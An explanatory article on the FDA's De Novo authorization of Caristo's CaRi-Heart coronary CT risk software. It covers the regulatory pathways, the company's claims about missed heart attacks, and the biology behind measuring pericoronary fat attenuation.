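# The FDA's De Novo authorization of CaRi-Heart, an AI test for coronary inflammation

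## What did the FDA authorize, and what gap is it meant to fill?

CaRi-Heart is medical software that estimates a person's risk of dying from cardiovascular disease, partly by examining the fat around the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle. It works on images from coronary CT angiography (CCTA), a CT scan in which an injected contrast dye makes these arteries stand out. On 29 July 2026 its maker, Caristo Diagnostics, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized the software through De Novo, the agency's route for low-to-moderate-risk devices with no existing equivalent on the market. Six days earlier, the company had still described CaRi-Heart as for investigational use only in the United States.

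A doctor who sends a scan for analysis gets two results. The first is the FAI-Score, which Caristo presents as a measure of inflammation in each coronary artery, given as a percentile for the patient's age and sex. FAI stands for fat attenuation index, a measure of how strongly the fat directly around the artery absorbs X-rays. The second is CaRi-Heart Risk, an estimate of the patient's chance of dying from cardiovascular disease within 10 years. It combines the FAI-Score, the plaque visible on the scan, and ordinary clinical risk factors.

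Caristo is a spin-out from the University of Oxford, where its co-founder Charalambos Antoniades holds a chair in cardiovascular medicine. In 2021, CaRi-Heart gained the CE mark needed for sale in Europe, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA clears AI-assisted CCTA software that assesses plaques for signs of heart disease*. Caristo also sells it in Switzerland, Australia and the United Kingdom. The company announced backing from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) in *Caristo Wins NICE Backing to Uncover Hidden Heart Risk Across the UK* (2026).

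### Which facts come from the FDA

Most published information about the authorization comes from Caristo's own announcement, including the description of the two outputs and the claim that CaRi-Heart is the "first and only" technology authorized in the US to quantify coronary inflammation from routine CCTA. AuntMinnie's *Caristo Diagnostics secures FDA authorization for coronary inflammation software* attributed most of these facts to the company. HCPLive's *CaRi-Heart Receives FDA De Novo Authorization for Coronary Inflammation* (2026) also reported that Caristo had built its submission on validation data published in *The Lancet*. Caristo's announcement said that validation results had appeared in *The Lancet*, but it did not say what evidence the company had given the FDA.

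The FDA's public databases confirm less. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry defines a "predictive indicator for long-term cardiovascular outcomes" as software that takes inputs such as medical images and risk factors and calculates a score, category or probability. The FDA places this device type in class II, its middle tier of risk. Doctors are to use it for preventive care, alongside other information about the patient. They must not base a patient's management on it alone, and it is not intended for acute care or for guiding the treatment of current disease. The FDA's *TPLC* (Total Product Life Cycle) database lists one granted review under this type, with Caristo as the manufacturer.

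Neither entry mentions "inflammation." That does not mean the FDA rejected Caristo's claim to measure it, since the definition of a device type also has to fit later products from other makers. But the entries support calling CaRi-Heart a risk predictor, not saying that it can "quantify coronary inflammation." They support the "first and only" claim only in the sense that Caristo is the one company with a granted device of this type, which is unsurprising because the type is so new.

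### Plaque, inflammation and the two scans

Coronary artery disease (CAD) begins when particles carrying cholesterol lodge in the wall of an artery. White blood cells move into the wall and swallow the cholesterol. Many of them die there, and over years the debris, scar tissue and calcium build up into plaque. Plaque can grow for decades without symptoms. If it narrows the artery severely, doctors call the disease obstructive, and the patient may feel chest pain on exertion. A heart attack usually starts when the cap of tissue over the plaque's fatty core tears. Blood meets the material inside and forms a clot that can shut the artery. This can happen even if the plaque had never narrowed the artery much.

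Inflammation, the activity of those white cells, helps plaque grow. It also contributes to the tearing, because the cells release enzymes that weaken the cap. Caristo calls coronary inflammation a key driver of the disease. Ron Blankstein, a Harvard Medical School cardiologist whom the company quotes, describes it more mildly as "an important contributor".

CCTA shows both the channel of the artery and its wall. A reader, or software such as Caristo's separate product CaRi-Plaque, can use the scan to determine the presence, extent and severity of plaque and any narrowing, as AuntMinnie's *FDA clears Caristo Diagnostics' coronary plaque detection tech* reported. A coronary artery calcium (CAC) score comes from a simpler CT scan without dye. It measures hardened plaque, whose calcium looks bright on CT, and a score of zero means that none was seen. The score misses soft plaque. Because calcium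 builds up slowly, the score also reflects accumulated disease and is a poor measure of how active that disease is now. In *FDA Grants De Novo Authorization for AI-Based Coronary Inflammation Quantification from CCTA Exams* (2026), Hall stressed using CaRi-Heart to find danger in patients who would otherwise be reassured by a low or zero CAC score.

Four measures recur in the evidence on all this.

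- Hounsfield units (HU) are the CT scale of how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, with water at 0 and fat at roughly -100.
- Major adverse cardiac events (MACE) are several outcomes counted as one; in ORFAN, the Oxford-led registry that supplies most of the evidence for CaRi-Heart, they are heart attack, new heart failure and cardiac death.
- A hazard ratio is how many times higher the rate of an event is in one group than in another over the follow-up.
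- The C-statistic, which papers also report as AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the event than to one who does not, so that 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

Hazard ratios and C-statistics both leave out the absolute risk. Tripling a risk of 1 in 1,000 and tripling a risk of 1 in 10 give the same hazard ratio. In *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (2026), Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues tested two standard American risk calculators on 6,098 adults aged 45 to 84. The older calculator and the newer one, PREVENT, had nearly identical C-statistics of 0.730 and 0.727. But in each risk group, only 50% to 64% of the number of events predicted by the older calculator occurred. A model can rank patients fairly well and still give them the wrong percentage, which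 matters for a product whose output is a percentage.

### The "nearly 50%" of first heart attacks

American doctors usually begin prevention with one of these calculators. They enter the patient's age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking status and diabetes status, and the calculator estimates the 10-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Under the rules in force until 2026, doctors typically offered a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to patients with a risk of 7.5% or above. Patients at "low" (under 5%) or "borderline" (5% to 7.5%) risk often had no further tests.

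Caristo describes the gap in this system with one statistic: nearly 50% of first heart attacks, it states, occur in people classified as "low-risk" by traditional assessment. The company cites a brief report that Anna Mueller and colleagues published in *JACC: Advances* in November 2025. They worked backwards from heart attacks. According to Mount Sinai's *Current Heart Attack Screening Tools Are Not Optimal*, they took patients under 66 with no known CAD who had come to two New York hospitals with a first heart attack between January 2020 and July 2025, and calculated the score each would have had two days earlier. Mount Sinai gives the sample as 474 patients, though its percentages use a base of 465, the number that HealthDay (2025) also reports. The HealthDay account has the full split:

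| Group two days before the heart attack | Older calculator | PREVENT |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 33% | 45% |
| Borderline risk | 12% | 16% |
| Intermediate risk | 34% | 23% |
| High risk | 10% | 3% |
| Qualified for a statin anyway (very high LDL cholesterol or diabetes) | 10% | 13% |

By the older calculator, 209 of 465 patients (45%) were at low or borderline risk, compared with 285 (61%) by PREVENT. Caristo's "nearly 50%" matches the 45% if "low-risk" includes the borderline group, since a third of patients were strictly low-risk.

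The 61% figure is already out of date. Saldivar Murphy and colleagues note that PREVENT produces estimates 40% to 50% lower than the older calculator. The 2026 US cholesterol guideline adopted PREVENT and lowered the cut-offs to match, so low risk now means under 3% and borderline means 3% to 5%. Mount Sinai's account suggests that Mueller's group used the old 5% line for both calculators. If so, the 45% in PREVENT's low row would now count as low or borderline, and the next 16% as intermediate. The share of this sample at low or borderline risk would therefore still be close to 45% under the current rules.

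The sample is a problem because it included only people under 66. Age weighs heavily in every such calculator, so many of them will have low scores, and most first heart attacks happen later in life. In *First myocardial infarction*, Nurmohamed, Ngo-Metzger and colleagues (2025) examined insurance and health records of 4.66 million Americans with a first heart attack. The median age was 70, and only a quarter of the patients were 60 or younger, so people under 66 made up between a quarter and a half of the patients. If 45% of those under 66 had low or borderline scores, that group would account for about 11% to 23% of all first heart attacks. Older patients with low scores would add to that share, but there are probably few of them.

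Saldivar Murphy and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. Their participants came from MESA, a long-running American study that enrolled people without known cardiovascular disease, and the median follow-up in this analysis was 10 years. Of 366 heart attacks, strokes and coronary deaths, 53 (14%) occurred in people whom the older calculator had put at low or borderline risk. With PREVENT and the 2026 cut-offs, the number was 66 (18%). MESA is an imperfect check because it counts strokes, it enrolled nobody under 45, and many participants started statins during follow-up, but both percentages are far below half. Caristo's sentence would be accurate if it said "in people under 66" and "low or borderline risk". The Mueller study does not support it as a statement about first heart attacks in general.

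Unlike a study of heart attack patients, MESA also includes people who stayed well. The older calculator classified about 45% of participants as being at low or borderline risk, and 1.9% of them had an event, compared with 9.3% of everyone else. Some heart attacks will always occur in a large group at low risk. That is a problem for prevention, but it doesn't mean the calculator can't distinguish people at higher risk from those at lower risk.

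### Whom the test could reach

CaRi-Heart would have missed most of the patients in Mueller's study because it needs a CCTA, a scan doctors mostly order for people with symptoms. People who feel well and have a low score don't routinely get one. In 60% of the study's patients, chest pain or breathlessness began less than two days before they reached hospital.

Mueller's colleague Amir Ahmadi concludes that doctors should use imaging to look directly for silent plaque. That is an argument for scanning more people, and it does not depend on measuring inflammation. Some of the study's authors disclosed ties to HeartFlow and Elucid BioImaging, two companies that sell analysis of coronary CT scans. One of the investigators, interviewed by AJMC (2024) about an earlier version of the work, stopped short of recommending screening the whole population, which would first need a randomized trial and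 evidence of cost-effectiveness.

The cheaper calcium scan already separates low-risk people by risk fairly well. Among MESA participants whom PREVENT rated low-risk, 0.9% of those with a CAC score of zero had an event within 10 years, compared with 7.0% of those who scored 100 or more. In the borderline group, the figures were 2.4% and 8.4%. Low-risk people with no visible calcium therefore have little absolute risk left to detect, and a new test would need a very large hazard ratio to identify any of them whose absolute risk is high. High-sensitivity C-reactive protein, a common blood test for inflammation, separated people less well in the same cohort. Among low- and borderline-risk people, 2.8% of those with a raised level had an event, compared with 1.7% of the rest. The blood test detects inflammation anywhere in the body, from arthritis to a chest infection, which is part of why a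 measurement taken beside the artery is appealing.

Today, CaRi-Heart can be used only for patients who have had a CCTA for another reason, typically chest pain. If the scan shows a severe narrowing, the next steps are fairly clear. If it shows modest plaque or none, the doctor has to decide how aggressively to treat the patient, and a measure of inflammation might help.

The test could only help if treatment followed. In Nurmohamed and colleagues' records, 82% of first heart attack patients had at least one documented risk factor beforehand, such as diabetes, smoking or abnormal cholesterol. That is probably an undercount, because billing codes recorded high blood pressure in only 27% of these patients, whose median age was 70, compared with 44% of the younger, healthier participants in MESA. Of the patients with a documented risk factor who had seen a doctor before the heart attack, 56%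 were taking no cardiovascular drug.

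## What does a De Novo authorization require, and what does it permit?

Under US law, software that uses a CT scan to estimate a patient's risk of death is a medical device, so Caristo could not market CaRi-Heart to US doctors until the FDA authorized it. The FDA regulates only some of the AI tools used in health care as devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The requirements for each device depend mostly on its class.

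Class I is for simple products such as bandages, class II for moderate-risk devices, and class III for devices whose failure can kill, such as implanted defibrillators. Every device has to meet general controls, which require its maker to register with the FDA, list the product, follow good manufacturing practice, label it truthfully and report injuries. Class II devices usually also have to meet special controls, which are requirements for one type of device, such as a specified clinical test or a warning on the label. General and special controls are not enough for class III devices, so the FDA examines each product on its own evidence.

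Most class II devices that need a review reach the market by 510(k) clearance. The maker compares its product with a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if this raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness and the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

Class III devices go through premarket approval. The maker has no predicate to rely on and must directly show reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

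De Novo exists because the law automatically puts a new device without a predicate in class III, even if it poses little danger. A De Novo request asks the FDA to put the device in class I or II instead. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, general controls, alone or with special controls, must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for the intended use. Premarket approval uses the same phrase for its standard, but for a De Novo device, the FDA has to be able to write rules that would make any product of that type acceptable.

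The FDA "clears" a 510(k), "grants" a De Novo request and "approves" a premarket application, so calling CaRi-Heart "FDA approved" is wrong.

Few device makers take the De Novo route. In *De Novo Requests for Diagnostic Devices*, Innolitics, a consultancy that guides companies through FDA review, counted three De Novo requests in 2010 and 47 in 2024, when there were 3,083 510(k) submissions. Until 2012, a company could request De Novo classification only after it had filed a 510(k) and the FDA had rejected its comparison to a device already on the market.

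### How Caristo cleared CaRi-Plaque by comparison

Caristo has used the ordinary 510(k) route twice. Its first US clearance was for CaRiCloud, an image-processing system. The FDA received the submission on 4 February 2020 and cleared the system on 21 May, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K200274*.

The FDA then cleared CaRi-Plaque, the company's plaque-measuring software, on 20 February 2025 (K242240). Its predicate was Autoplaque 3.0, from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. In the summary accompanying the clearance letter (FDA, 2025), Caristo argued that the two products have the same intended use because both process scans and measure the anatomy in them. Autoplaque runs on a computer at the clinic, while CaRi-Plaque runs over the web, with trained operators who may be elsewhere. Caristo cited CaRiCloud, which already worked this way, as a "reference device". A reference device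 supports one part of the comparison and does not replace the predicate.

The two programs also find plaque differently. Autoplaque marks it out with machine learning, while CaRi-Plaque uses thresholds and lets an operator edit the result. AuntMinnie's description of CaRi-Plaque as "AI-enabled" therefore does not quite fit, but the difference in method did not matter for the clearance. Caristo argued that a comparison with expert readings could test either method.

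The company ran that comparison on scans from 117 patients at four sites, two of them in the United States. Caristo calculated how closely the software's measurements correlated with those of independent experts. The correlation (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship) was 0.985 for total plaque volume, 0.930 for the most severe narrowing, and 0.817 for low-density plaque, which is soft and fatty. The software and the experts agreed only 63.3% of the time on the remodeling index, a measure of how far an artery has bulged outward around its plaque.

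A high correlation doesn't prove that measurements are accurate, since software that overstated every volume by a fifth could still have a perfect correlation of 1. The FDA still accepted the evidence as enough to show equivalence. The study did not follow patients to see who had a heart attack, and did not need to, because Caristo was asking to sell a measuring tool.

### Why CaRi-Heart had no predicate

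The FDA's reasoning on CaRi-Heart is not public, but the devices that were already on the market make the problem fairly clear.

The FDA had already cleared AI-CVD, software that reports the volume of fat around the heart, calcium scores, and measures of how strongly the liver and lungs absorb X-rays, according to a device description reproduced by Innolitics. Measuring fat on a CT scan was therefore probably not the obstacle. AI-CVD presents its figures as plain measurements, but Caristo wanted to tell doctors that a measurement of fat reflects inflammation in the artery next to it, and to use that measurement to estimate a patient's chance of dying within 10 years. A predicate for plaque volume or fat volume does not cover either claim.

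Predictive software for the heart also existed. FDA's *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Adjunctive Predictive Cardiovascular Indicator* (2022) created a class II device type with a name similar to CaRi-Heart's. But the FDA definition of one variant covers software that analyzes vital signs and predicts events over a "medium-term period", whereas CaRi-Heart analyzes a scan and predicts a decade ahead. Another product, eCART, uses vital signs and other electronic health record data to flag patients already on a hospital ward who may die or need intensive care, according to Innolitics' copy of its record. CADScor, which reached the market by De Novo, uses heart sounds to calculate the risk that a patient has coronary artery disease now, according to Innolitics' *CADScor System*.

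A company would have trouble using one of these devices as a predicate because a 10-year forecast raises a different question of effectiveness. An expert can check a plaque volume by measuring the same scan again, and a ward team learns within days whether a patient has deteriorated. To check a 10-year risk of death, researchers have to follow a large group of people for years and count who died.

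### From request to order

Caristo therefore had to ask for a new device type. A company can make a De Novo request after a failed 510(k), or directly if it concludes that no predicate exists. In the request, the company describes the device and its intended use and submits its evidence.

FDA reviewers list the ways the device could harm a patient and match each with controls that would reduce the risk. If the controls provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, the agency issues a classification order; if not, the device stays in class III. The order is a letter to the company that contains the indications for use (which patients the device is for, and for what purpose), a definition of the new device type, and the special controls.

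By law, the FDA has 120 days to classify a device, but it took 327 days with CaRi-Heart, according to a third-party listing, *FDA 510(k) Cardiovascular Devices*. The listing gives the file number as DEN250042 and the decision date as 28 July 2026, the day before Caristo's announcement, so the request must have reached the agency in early September 2025. That pace is not unusual. Two other software makers that won De Novo orders in 2026 waited 186 and 331 days. All three waits include any time the FDA spent waiting for a company's answers.

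The listing also labels CaRi-Heart "Not Cleared", which could alarm anyone who looks it up. The label probably appears because the website sorts every decision by whether it was a 510(k) clearance, and a De Novo grant is not one. The FDA's own database records the decision for Caristo as "granted".

The law requires the FDA to announce the new classification in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, within 30 days of an order. A June notice by the FDA (2026) announces the classification of a different type of software, which uses machine learning to take measurements from medical images. It places that type in class II and adds its special controls to the federal regulations. The agency also publishes decision summaries, such as *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software*, which covers a product of the same type.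 These summaries are where outsiders can normally read what clinical data a company submitted.

### What is missing from the public record on CaRi-Heart

The FDA's classification entry lists CaRi-Heart's device type under product code SIU and regulation number 21 CFR 870.2215. The agency's cardiovascular specialists handle this device type, and its makers cannot use "summary malfunction reporting", which lets makers of some devices report malfunctions in batches.

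The entry does not include CaRi-Heart's indications for use, its special controls or the evidence behind the decision. Those belong in the order letter and the decision summary, neither of which has been found. Order letters for other De Novo devices are public, so the letter to Caristo may already be available or could appear at any time. Innolitics' *Libre Duo 10 Day Continuous Dual Glucose Ketone Monitoring System*, for example, reproduces the order letter for a glucose and ketone monitor.

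MedTech Dive points to research in patients who have chest pain but no obstructive disease. It is unclear whether the FDA limited CaRi-Heart to patients like these or allowed it for anyone with a suitable scan. It is also unclear what age range is permitted and whether the software may analyze patients who already have a stent or have had a heart attack. The indications would answer these questions. The order would also show whether the FDA accepted the word "inflammation" for the FAI-Score or described that output more neutrally.

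The trade publication HCPLive made the fullest claim about the evidence, reporting that the submission drew on outcomes data from ORFAN as well as the validation data in *The Lancet*. Its source was Caristo's announcement. In the version carried in HMP Global Learning Network's *Caristo Diagnostics’ CaRi-Heart Coronary Inflammation Technology Authorized by U.S. FDA*, the company describes CaRi-Heart as "supported by" ORFAN. That phrase describes the product, but HCPLive seems to have read it as describing the FDA submission. The reading is plausible, since Caristo would have had little reason to leave out its main source of evidence, but it is still a guess about which analyses the FDA saw and which of them persuaded its reviewers.

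A published summary would answer only part of this question. FDA cautions in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that its public summaries leave out most of the information a company may submit.

### What special controls look like

Two other De Novo orders from 2026 give an idea of what the FDA requires of software that produces an estimate, though CaRi-Heart's controls may differ.

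On 22 May, the FDA (2026) granted a request from Cardiosense, a Chicago company, for its PCWP Analysis Software. The software estimates pulmonary capillary wedge pressure (PCWP) without a catheter in certain patients with heart failure. Doctors otherwise measure this pressure by threading a catheter through the heart into an artery of the lung. This order is probably the better guide to CaRi-Heart, because the FDA division that signed it is also responsible for CaRi-Heart's device type.

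The other order, reproduced in Innolitics' *Delivery Date AI (DEN250007)*, is dated 11 February. Delivery Date AI analyzes ultrasound images to predict when a woman will give birth. It is for women 14 to 36 weeks pregnant with one baby who have no reliable due date.

| | PCWP Analysis Software | Delivery Date AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for checking the output | A reference measurement of the pressure, across the full range found in patients | Known delivery dates |
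| Test data | Representative of the intended patients, including by race, ethnicity, sex and age | Independent of the training data, with enough cases in each important subgroup to estimate accuracy there |
| Guard against misreading | A usability assessment, and a warning to use the result only alongside other information | An explanation in the software of what the date means, and a statement that it does not assess the risk of preterm birth |
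| After launch | A plan to monitor performance in real use and keep users informed of it | The same |

The FDA bases the controls on the risks it identifies. For the PCWP software, it worried that an inaccurate estimate would lead to the wrong treatment, that doctors would misread the number or rely on it too heavily, and that the software would fail or give no result. Clinical testing addresses the risk of inaccurate estimates, and labeling and the usability assessment address overreliance.

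CaRi-Heart carries much the same risks. Overestimating a patient's risk could put them on drugs they don't need, and underestimating it could reassure a patient who ought to be treated. If the FDA followed its usual pattern, it required Caristo to test the estimates against recorded deaths, report how accurate they are in different groups of patients, and print the results on the label.

Monitoring after launch would be harder for CaRi-Heart than for either of these products. A hospital can compare an estimated pressure with a catheter reading on the same day, and it can check a predicted birth date within months. If the FDA asked Caristo for a similar plan, the company could check early deaths against its predictions, but it couldn't fully test a 10-year estimate made in 2026 until 2036. Until then, it could also watch for warning signs, such as scores that drift when hospitals change scanners.

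The PCWP order also covers a predetermined change control plan, a list of software changes that the FDA has reviewed in advance and that the company can make without filing again. It is unknown whether Caristo has such a plan. Without one, any change that could significantly affect CaRi-Heart's safety or effectiveness, such as retraining the risk model on new patients, would probably need a new 510(k).

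### What Caristo and its rivals may now do

A De Novo order lets a company start selling its device immediately, as long as the device matches the company's description and the company meets the general and special controls. The order does not require insurers to pay for the device.

CaRi-Heart's permitted role is narrower than Caristo's publicity might suggest. The FDA cleared CaRi-Plaque to "aid in determining treatment paths", but its definition of CaRi-Heart's device type limits such devices to preventive care and excludes directing the treatment of current disease. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because a person with plaque in the coronary arteries has a current disease, and a statin both treats it and helps prevent a heart attack. The indications for use may define the distinction more precisely. As with any device, doctors may go beyond the indications at their own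 judgment, but Caristo may not advertise the product for uses that the FDA has not authorized.

The order also lets competitors cite CaRi-Heart as a predicate in a 510(k), the submission type the FDA lists for later devices of this kind. A competitor would have to show that its product has the same intended use, raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness, and meets the special controls the FDA set when it authorized CaRi-Heart.

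A later device might not have to measure inflammation to belong to the same type, because the type's definition does not mention it. A company that estimates risk from plaque or calcium, without analyzing the surrounding fat, could argue that its device qualifies. The FDA might disagree in a particular case, but the wording does not rule this out. Now that Caristo has established the category, other companies may get through review faster than it did.

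### Why authorization does not show that patients live longer

Under FDA regulations, a device is effective if using it as labeled will give "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the people it is intended for. For a drug-coated stent, that might mean fewer repeat operations. For predictive software, the FDA can accept an accurate and useful prediction as the result.

In one comparison order, Cardiosense had to show that its estimates agreed with a reference measurement, but the special controls do not require evidence that patients with heart failure then stayed out of hospital. In the other, the maker of Delivery Date AI had to compare predicted dates with actual delivery dates, but did not have to show that mothers or babies fared better. Caristo may have given the FDA evidence that CaRi-Heart benefits patients, but the De Novo standard did not require it to.

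An accurate risk estimate may not help a patient if the doctor already planned to prescribe a statin or the patient declines to take it. Extra treatment may also help people with high scores less than their risk suggests, because a marker can predict death without identifying the patients a drug will save. To find out whether CaRi-Heart lengthens lives, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to doctors who see the result or doctors who do not, and compare how many die in each group.

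## How can the fat around an artery reveal inflammation in its wall?

CaRi-Heart examines the fat just outside an artery, on the theory that inflammation in the artery wall alters the make-up of this fat. It does not detect the inflammation directly, because white blood cells in a thin artery wall barely change how the wall looks on a CT scan.

No sheet of connective tissue separates a coronary artery from the fat around it, so molecules can diffuse from one to the other. The fat contains mature fat cells, each holding a large droplet of lipid, and preadipocytes, immature cells that can fill with lipid and become fat cells. Antoniades, Kotanidis and Berman (2019), in *State-of-the-art review article. Atherosclerosis affecting fat*, describe what happens beside an inflamed artery:

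1. The artery wall releases cytokines, proteins that carry signals between cells.
2. The cytokines diffuse into the fat, where they keep preadipocytes from maturing and make mature fat cells break down their lipid.
3. The fat cells shrink. Water takes up more of the space inside and between them, and small blood vessels nearby may leak fluid into the tissue.
4. Water absorbs X-rays more strongly than lipid, so the fat's CT value rises from roughly -100 HU towards zero.

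Researchers liken the loss of fat around an inflamed artery to cachexia, the wasting of body fat in illnesses such as advanced cancer, except that it happens within millimetres of the artery.

Signals also travel from the fat to the artery. *The Emerging Role of CT-Based Imaging in Adipose Tissue and Coronary Inflammation* (Yuvaraj, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) explains that in obesity, enlarged fat cells release molecules that can inflame a nearby artery. Most researchers used to think of pericoronary fat mainly as a cause of coronary disease. The direction matters for CaRi-Heart because a high CT value is weaker evidence about the artery if the problem starts in the fat.

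### The tissue and cell experiments

Most of the direct evidence for this mechanism comes from one Oxford-led project, reported in *Detecting human coronary inflammation by imaging perivascular fat* (Antonopoulos, Sanna and colleagues, 2017). Antoniades designed and directed the project. The paper disclosed a patent application on the method, and Antoniades is a founder, shareholder and director of Caristo.

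The researchers first tested whether CT can show how much lipid fat cells hold, and they found good evidence that it can. During heart operations on 453 patients, surgeons took fat from under the skin, inside the chest and the surface of the heart. The team scanned the samples with CT and measured the activity of genes that fat cells switch on as they mature. Samples with more mature cells had more negative CT values. Among the 44 biopsies that the team compared under a microscope, those with larger cells also had more negative values. In 105 of the patients, CT values measured in the body correlated with those of the removed tissue.

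They then tested whether an inflamed artery can change the fat. Fresh coronary arteries are hard to obtain, so they used small discs of aorta left over from bypass operations. They kept some discs for a week in angiotensin II, a hormone that provokes inflammation, and these discs produced more of the cytokines IL-6, TNF-α and IFN-γ. After washing the hormone off, they cultured each disc alongside preadipocytes from the same patient's pericoronary fat.

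Preadipocytes grown alone stored the most lipid, those grown beside untreated aorta stored less, and those beside inflamed aorta stored the least. When the researchers added the three cytokines without any artery, the cells again stored less lipid and also multiplied faster. The experiments were small, with six or seven samples per comparison, but they show that an artery can reduce lipid storage in nearby fat cells.

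Finally, the team compared fat attached to the right coronary artery with fat from 2 cm away in the same patients. The fat cells beside the artery were smaller and less mature, but the two samples had similar levels of cytokine gene activity and similar numbers of macrophages, the white cells that swallow debris. Antonopoulos and colleagues concluded that the signal came from the artery and not from inflammation within the fat. This is reasonable, but it rests on finding no difference in at most ten pairs of samples. The team also didn't measure inflammation in the artery walls, so the comparison doesn't show that patients with more inflamed walls had smaller fat cells.

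### What the raw FAI measures

The raw FAI is the average CT value of a layer of fat around an artery. Three rules determine what the average includes.

- **Segment.** The standard segment is 40 mm of the right coronary artery, beginning 10 mm from where it leaves the aorta. Skipping the first 10 mm keeps out fat that lies against the aorta.
- **Distance.** The sleeve extends from the outer wall of the artery to a distance equal to the segment's average diameter. Around an artery 4 mm wide, it is 4 mm thick.
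- **Voxels.** A voxel is one of the small blocks that make up a CT image. Only voxels from -190 to -30 HU count, which removes most muscle, blood and calcium.

The distance is a convention, since pericoronary fat has no clear biological boundary, as Antonopoulos and colleagues acknowledged. Antoniades and colleagues later wrote, though, that the make-up of the fat levels off at about one artery diameter. Other researchers commonly use a fixed thickness of 3 mm, according to *Evaluation of pericoronary adipose tissue attenuation on CT* (Ma, Fari and colleagues, 2023). The team chose the right coronary artery because it has few large side branches and plenty of fat around it. The same method works on the first part of the other two main arteries.

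The 2017 paper defines the FAI as average attenuation, but Antoniades and colleagues wrote two years later that it differs from the "crude" average because the algorithm applies corrections and weighting. Hoang, Chansomphou and Trinh (2026), in *Pericoronary Adipose Tissue Imaging on Coronary CT Angiography*, warn that researchers have used "FAI" for both measures, and that neither is interchangeable with the FAI-Score that Caristo sells.

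A simplified mixture of lipid and water shows why more water raises the HU value. Real tissue also contains protein and blood, but suppose it held only lipid, at -100 HU, and water, at 0 HU. Fat that is 90% lipid and 10% water would then average 0.9 × (-100) + 0.1 × 0 = -90 HU. If the share of water rose to 20%, the average would be -80 HU, an increase of 1 HU for each percentage point of water.

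The raw FAI can miss the wettest tissue because it excludes voxels above -30 HU. For example, if nine voxels measure -80 HU and a tenth is so watery that it measures -25 HU, their true average is -74.5 HU, but the raw FAI discards the tenth voxel and comes out at -80 HU.

Among the 105 surgical patients with scans, the fat on the surface of the heart averaged between about -82 and -61 HU, compared with -108 to -89 HU for fat under the skin. Because each range spans only about 20 HU, differences of a few HU between patients matter, and so does anything else that can shift the average by that much.

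### Scans of patients, including after a heart attack

Antonopoulos and colleagues next analyzed CCTA scans from 273 patients, 156 of them with CAD. They divided the fat around the right coronary artery into twenty layers, each 1 mm thick. CT values became more negative with distance from the artery, which fits their earlier finding that fat cells farther out are larger. Close to the artery, values were higher in patients with CAD than in the others, but at 20 mm there was no difference.

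Blurring at the edge of the artery, where one voxel can contain both wall and fat, could produce some of this gradient, but it would not so easily explain why the two groups differed. Statin use would not easily explain the difference either. Statins were taken by 78% of the CAD patients and 18% of the others, so if they reduce inflammation, they should have narrowed the gap.

Researchers studied ten people who had just had a heart attack. Doctors had opened the blocked artery with a stent, a small metal tube, and each patient had a CCTA within 72 hours. The FAI was 8.8 HU higher around the plaque that had caused the heart attack than around the artery just upstream. In the mixture above, a difference that large would take almost 9 percentage points more water.

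A stent might distort the image or injure the artery, so the researchers looked at seven other plaques that had received stents in the same patients during the same session, and at 13 plaques in stable patients whose stents were at least three months old. Neither group had a comparable rise, which makes the stents an unlikely explanation.

The paper also says that the method can detect "vulnerable" plaques, those likely to rupture. These scans cannot show that, because all ten plaques had already ruptured. A torn plaque, a clot and damaged heart muscle could all cause swelling nearby, so the FAI might have been normal a week earlier.

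Five of the patients returned for a second scan five weeks later, and the FAI around the plaque had fallen, while it had not changed in five stable patients. The team reported a p-value of 0.04 for the fall, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But with five pairs of scans, the lowest exact two-sided p-value possible with the test they named is 0.0625, so the published figure probably comes from an approximation designed for larger samples. The direction of the change is plausible, but five patients is a very small sample.

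### What else could change the fat's CT value?

People with obesity tend to have large, lipid-filled fat cells throughout the body, which makes all of their fat more negative on CT. Antoniades and colleagues acknowledge that an uncorrected average will therefore underestimate coronary inflammation in people with obesity and overestimate it in lean people, so they correct for the patient's background fat.

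The 2017 paper had already proposed one way to do this, the volumetric perivascular characterization index. The index is the difference between the FAI beside the artery and the FAI 2 cm away, as a percentage of the value beside the artery. With -75 HU near the artery and -87 HU farther out, it is 100 × 12 / 75 = 16. A factor that shifts the HU values of all the fat equally mostly cancels out.

Research on a similar correction supports the idea that background fat matters. *Association of Relative Pericoronary Adipose Tissue Attenuation with Coronary Artery Calcification Severity* reports that raw values had no consistent link with coronary calcium until the researchers adjusted for each patient's subcutaneous fat. They took the link as a sign that the measure reflects inflammation in the artery. Antonopoulos and colleagues, however, found no correlation between the FAI and calcium in the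 same stretch of artery, and took this as a sign that the FAI captures something calcium does not. Both interpretations could be right in their own setting. But calcium is a poor measure of inflammation, and if a correlation and its absence both count as support, comparing a fat measure with calcium doesn't really test it.

The contrast dye used in CCTA travels through small vessels in the fat as well as through the arteries. Wu, Song and colleagues scanned nine patients repeatedly as the dye passed through (*Cardiac CT Perfusion Imaging of Pericoronary Adipose Tissue (PCAT) Highlighting Potential Confounds*, 2025). Pericoronary fat brightened by about 12 HU, compared with about 3 HU for fat on the heart's surface farther from the arteries.

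The fat around arteries without a severe narrowing averaged -74 HU two seconds before the dye peaked in the aorta, -70 HU at the peak, and -67 HU two seconds after it. Two patients with identical fat could have readings 7 HU apart because they were scanned at different moments relative to the peak. Fat beyond a severe narrowing seemed to brighten less, but with so few patients the difference could easily be chance.

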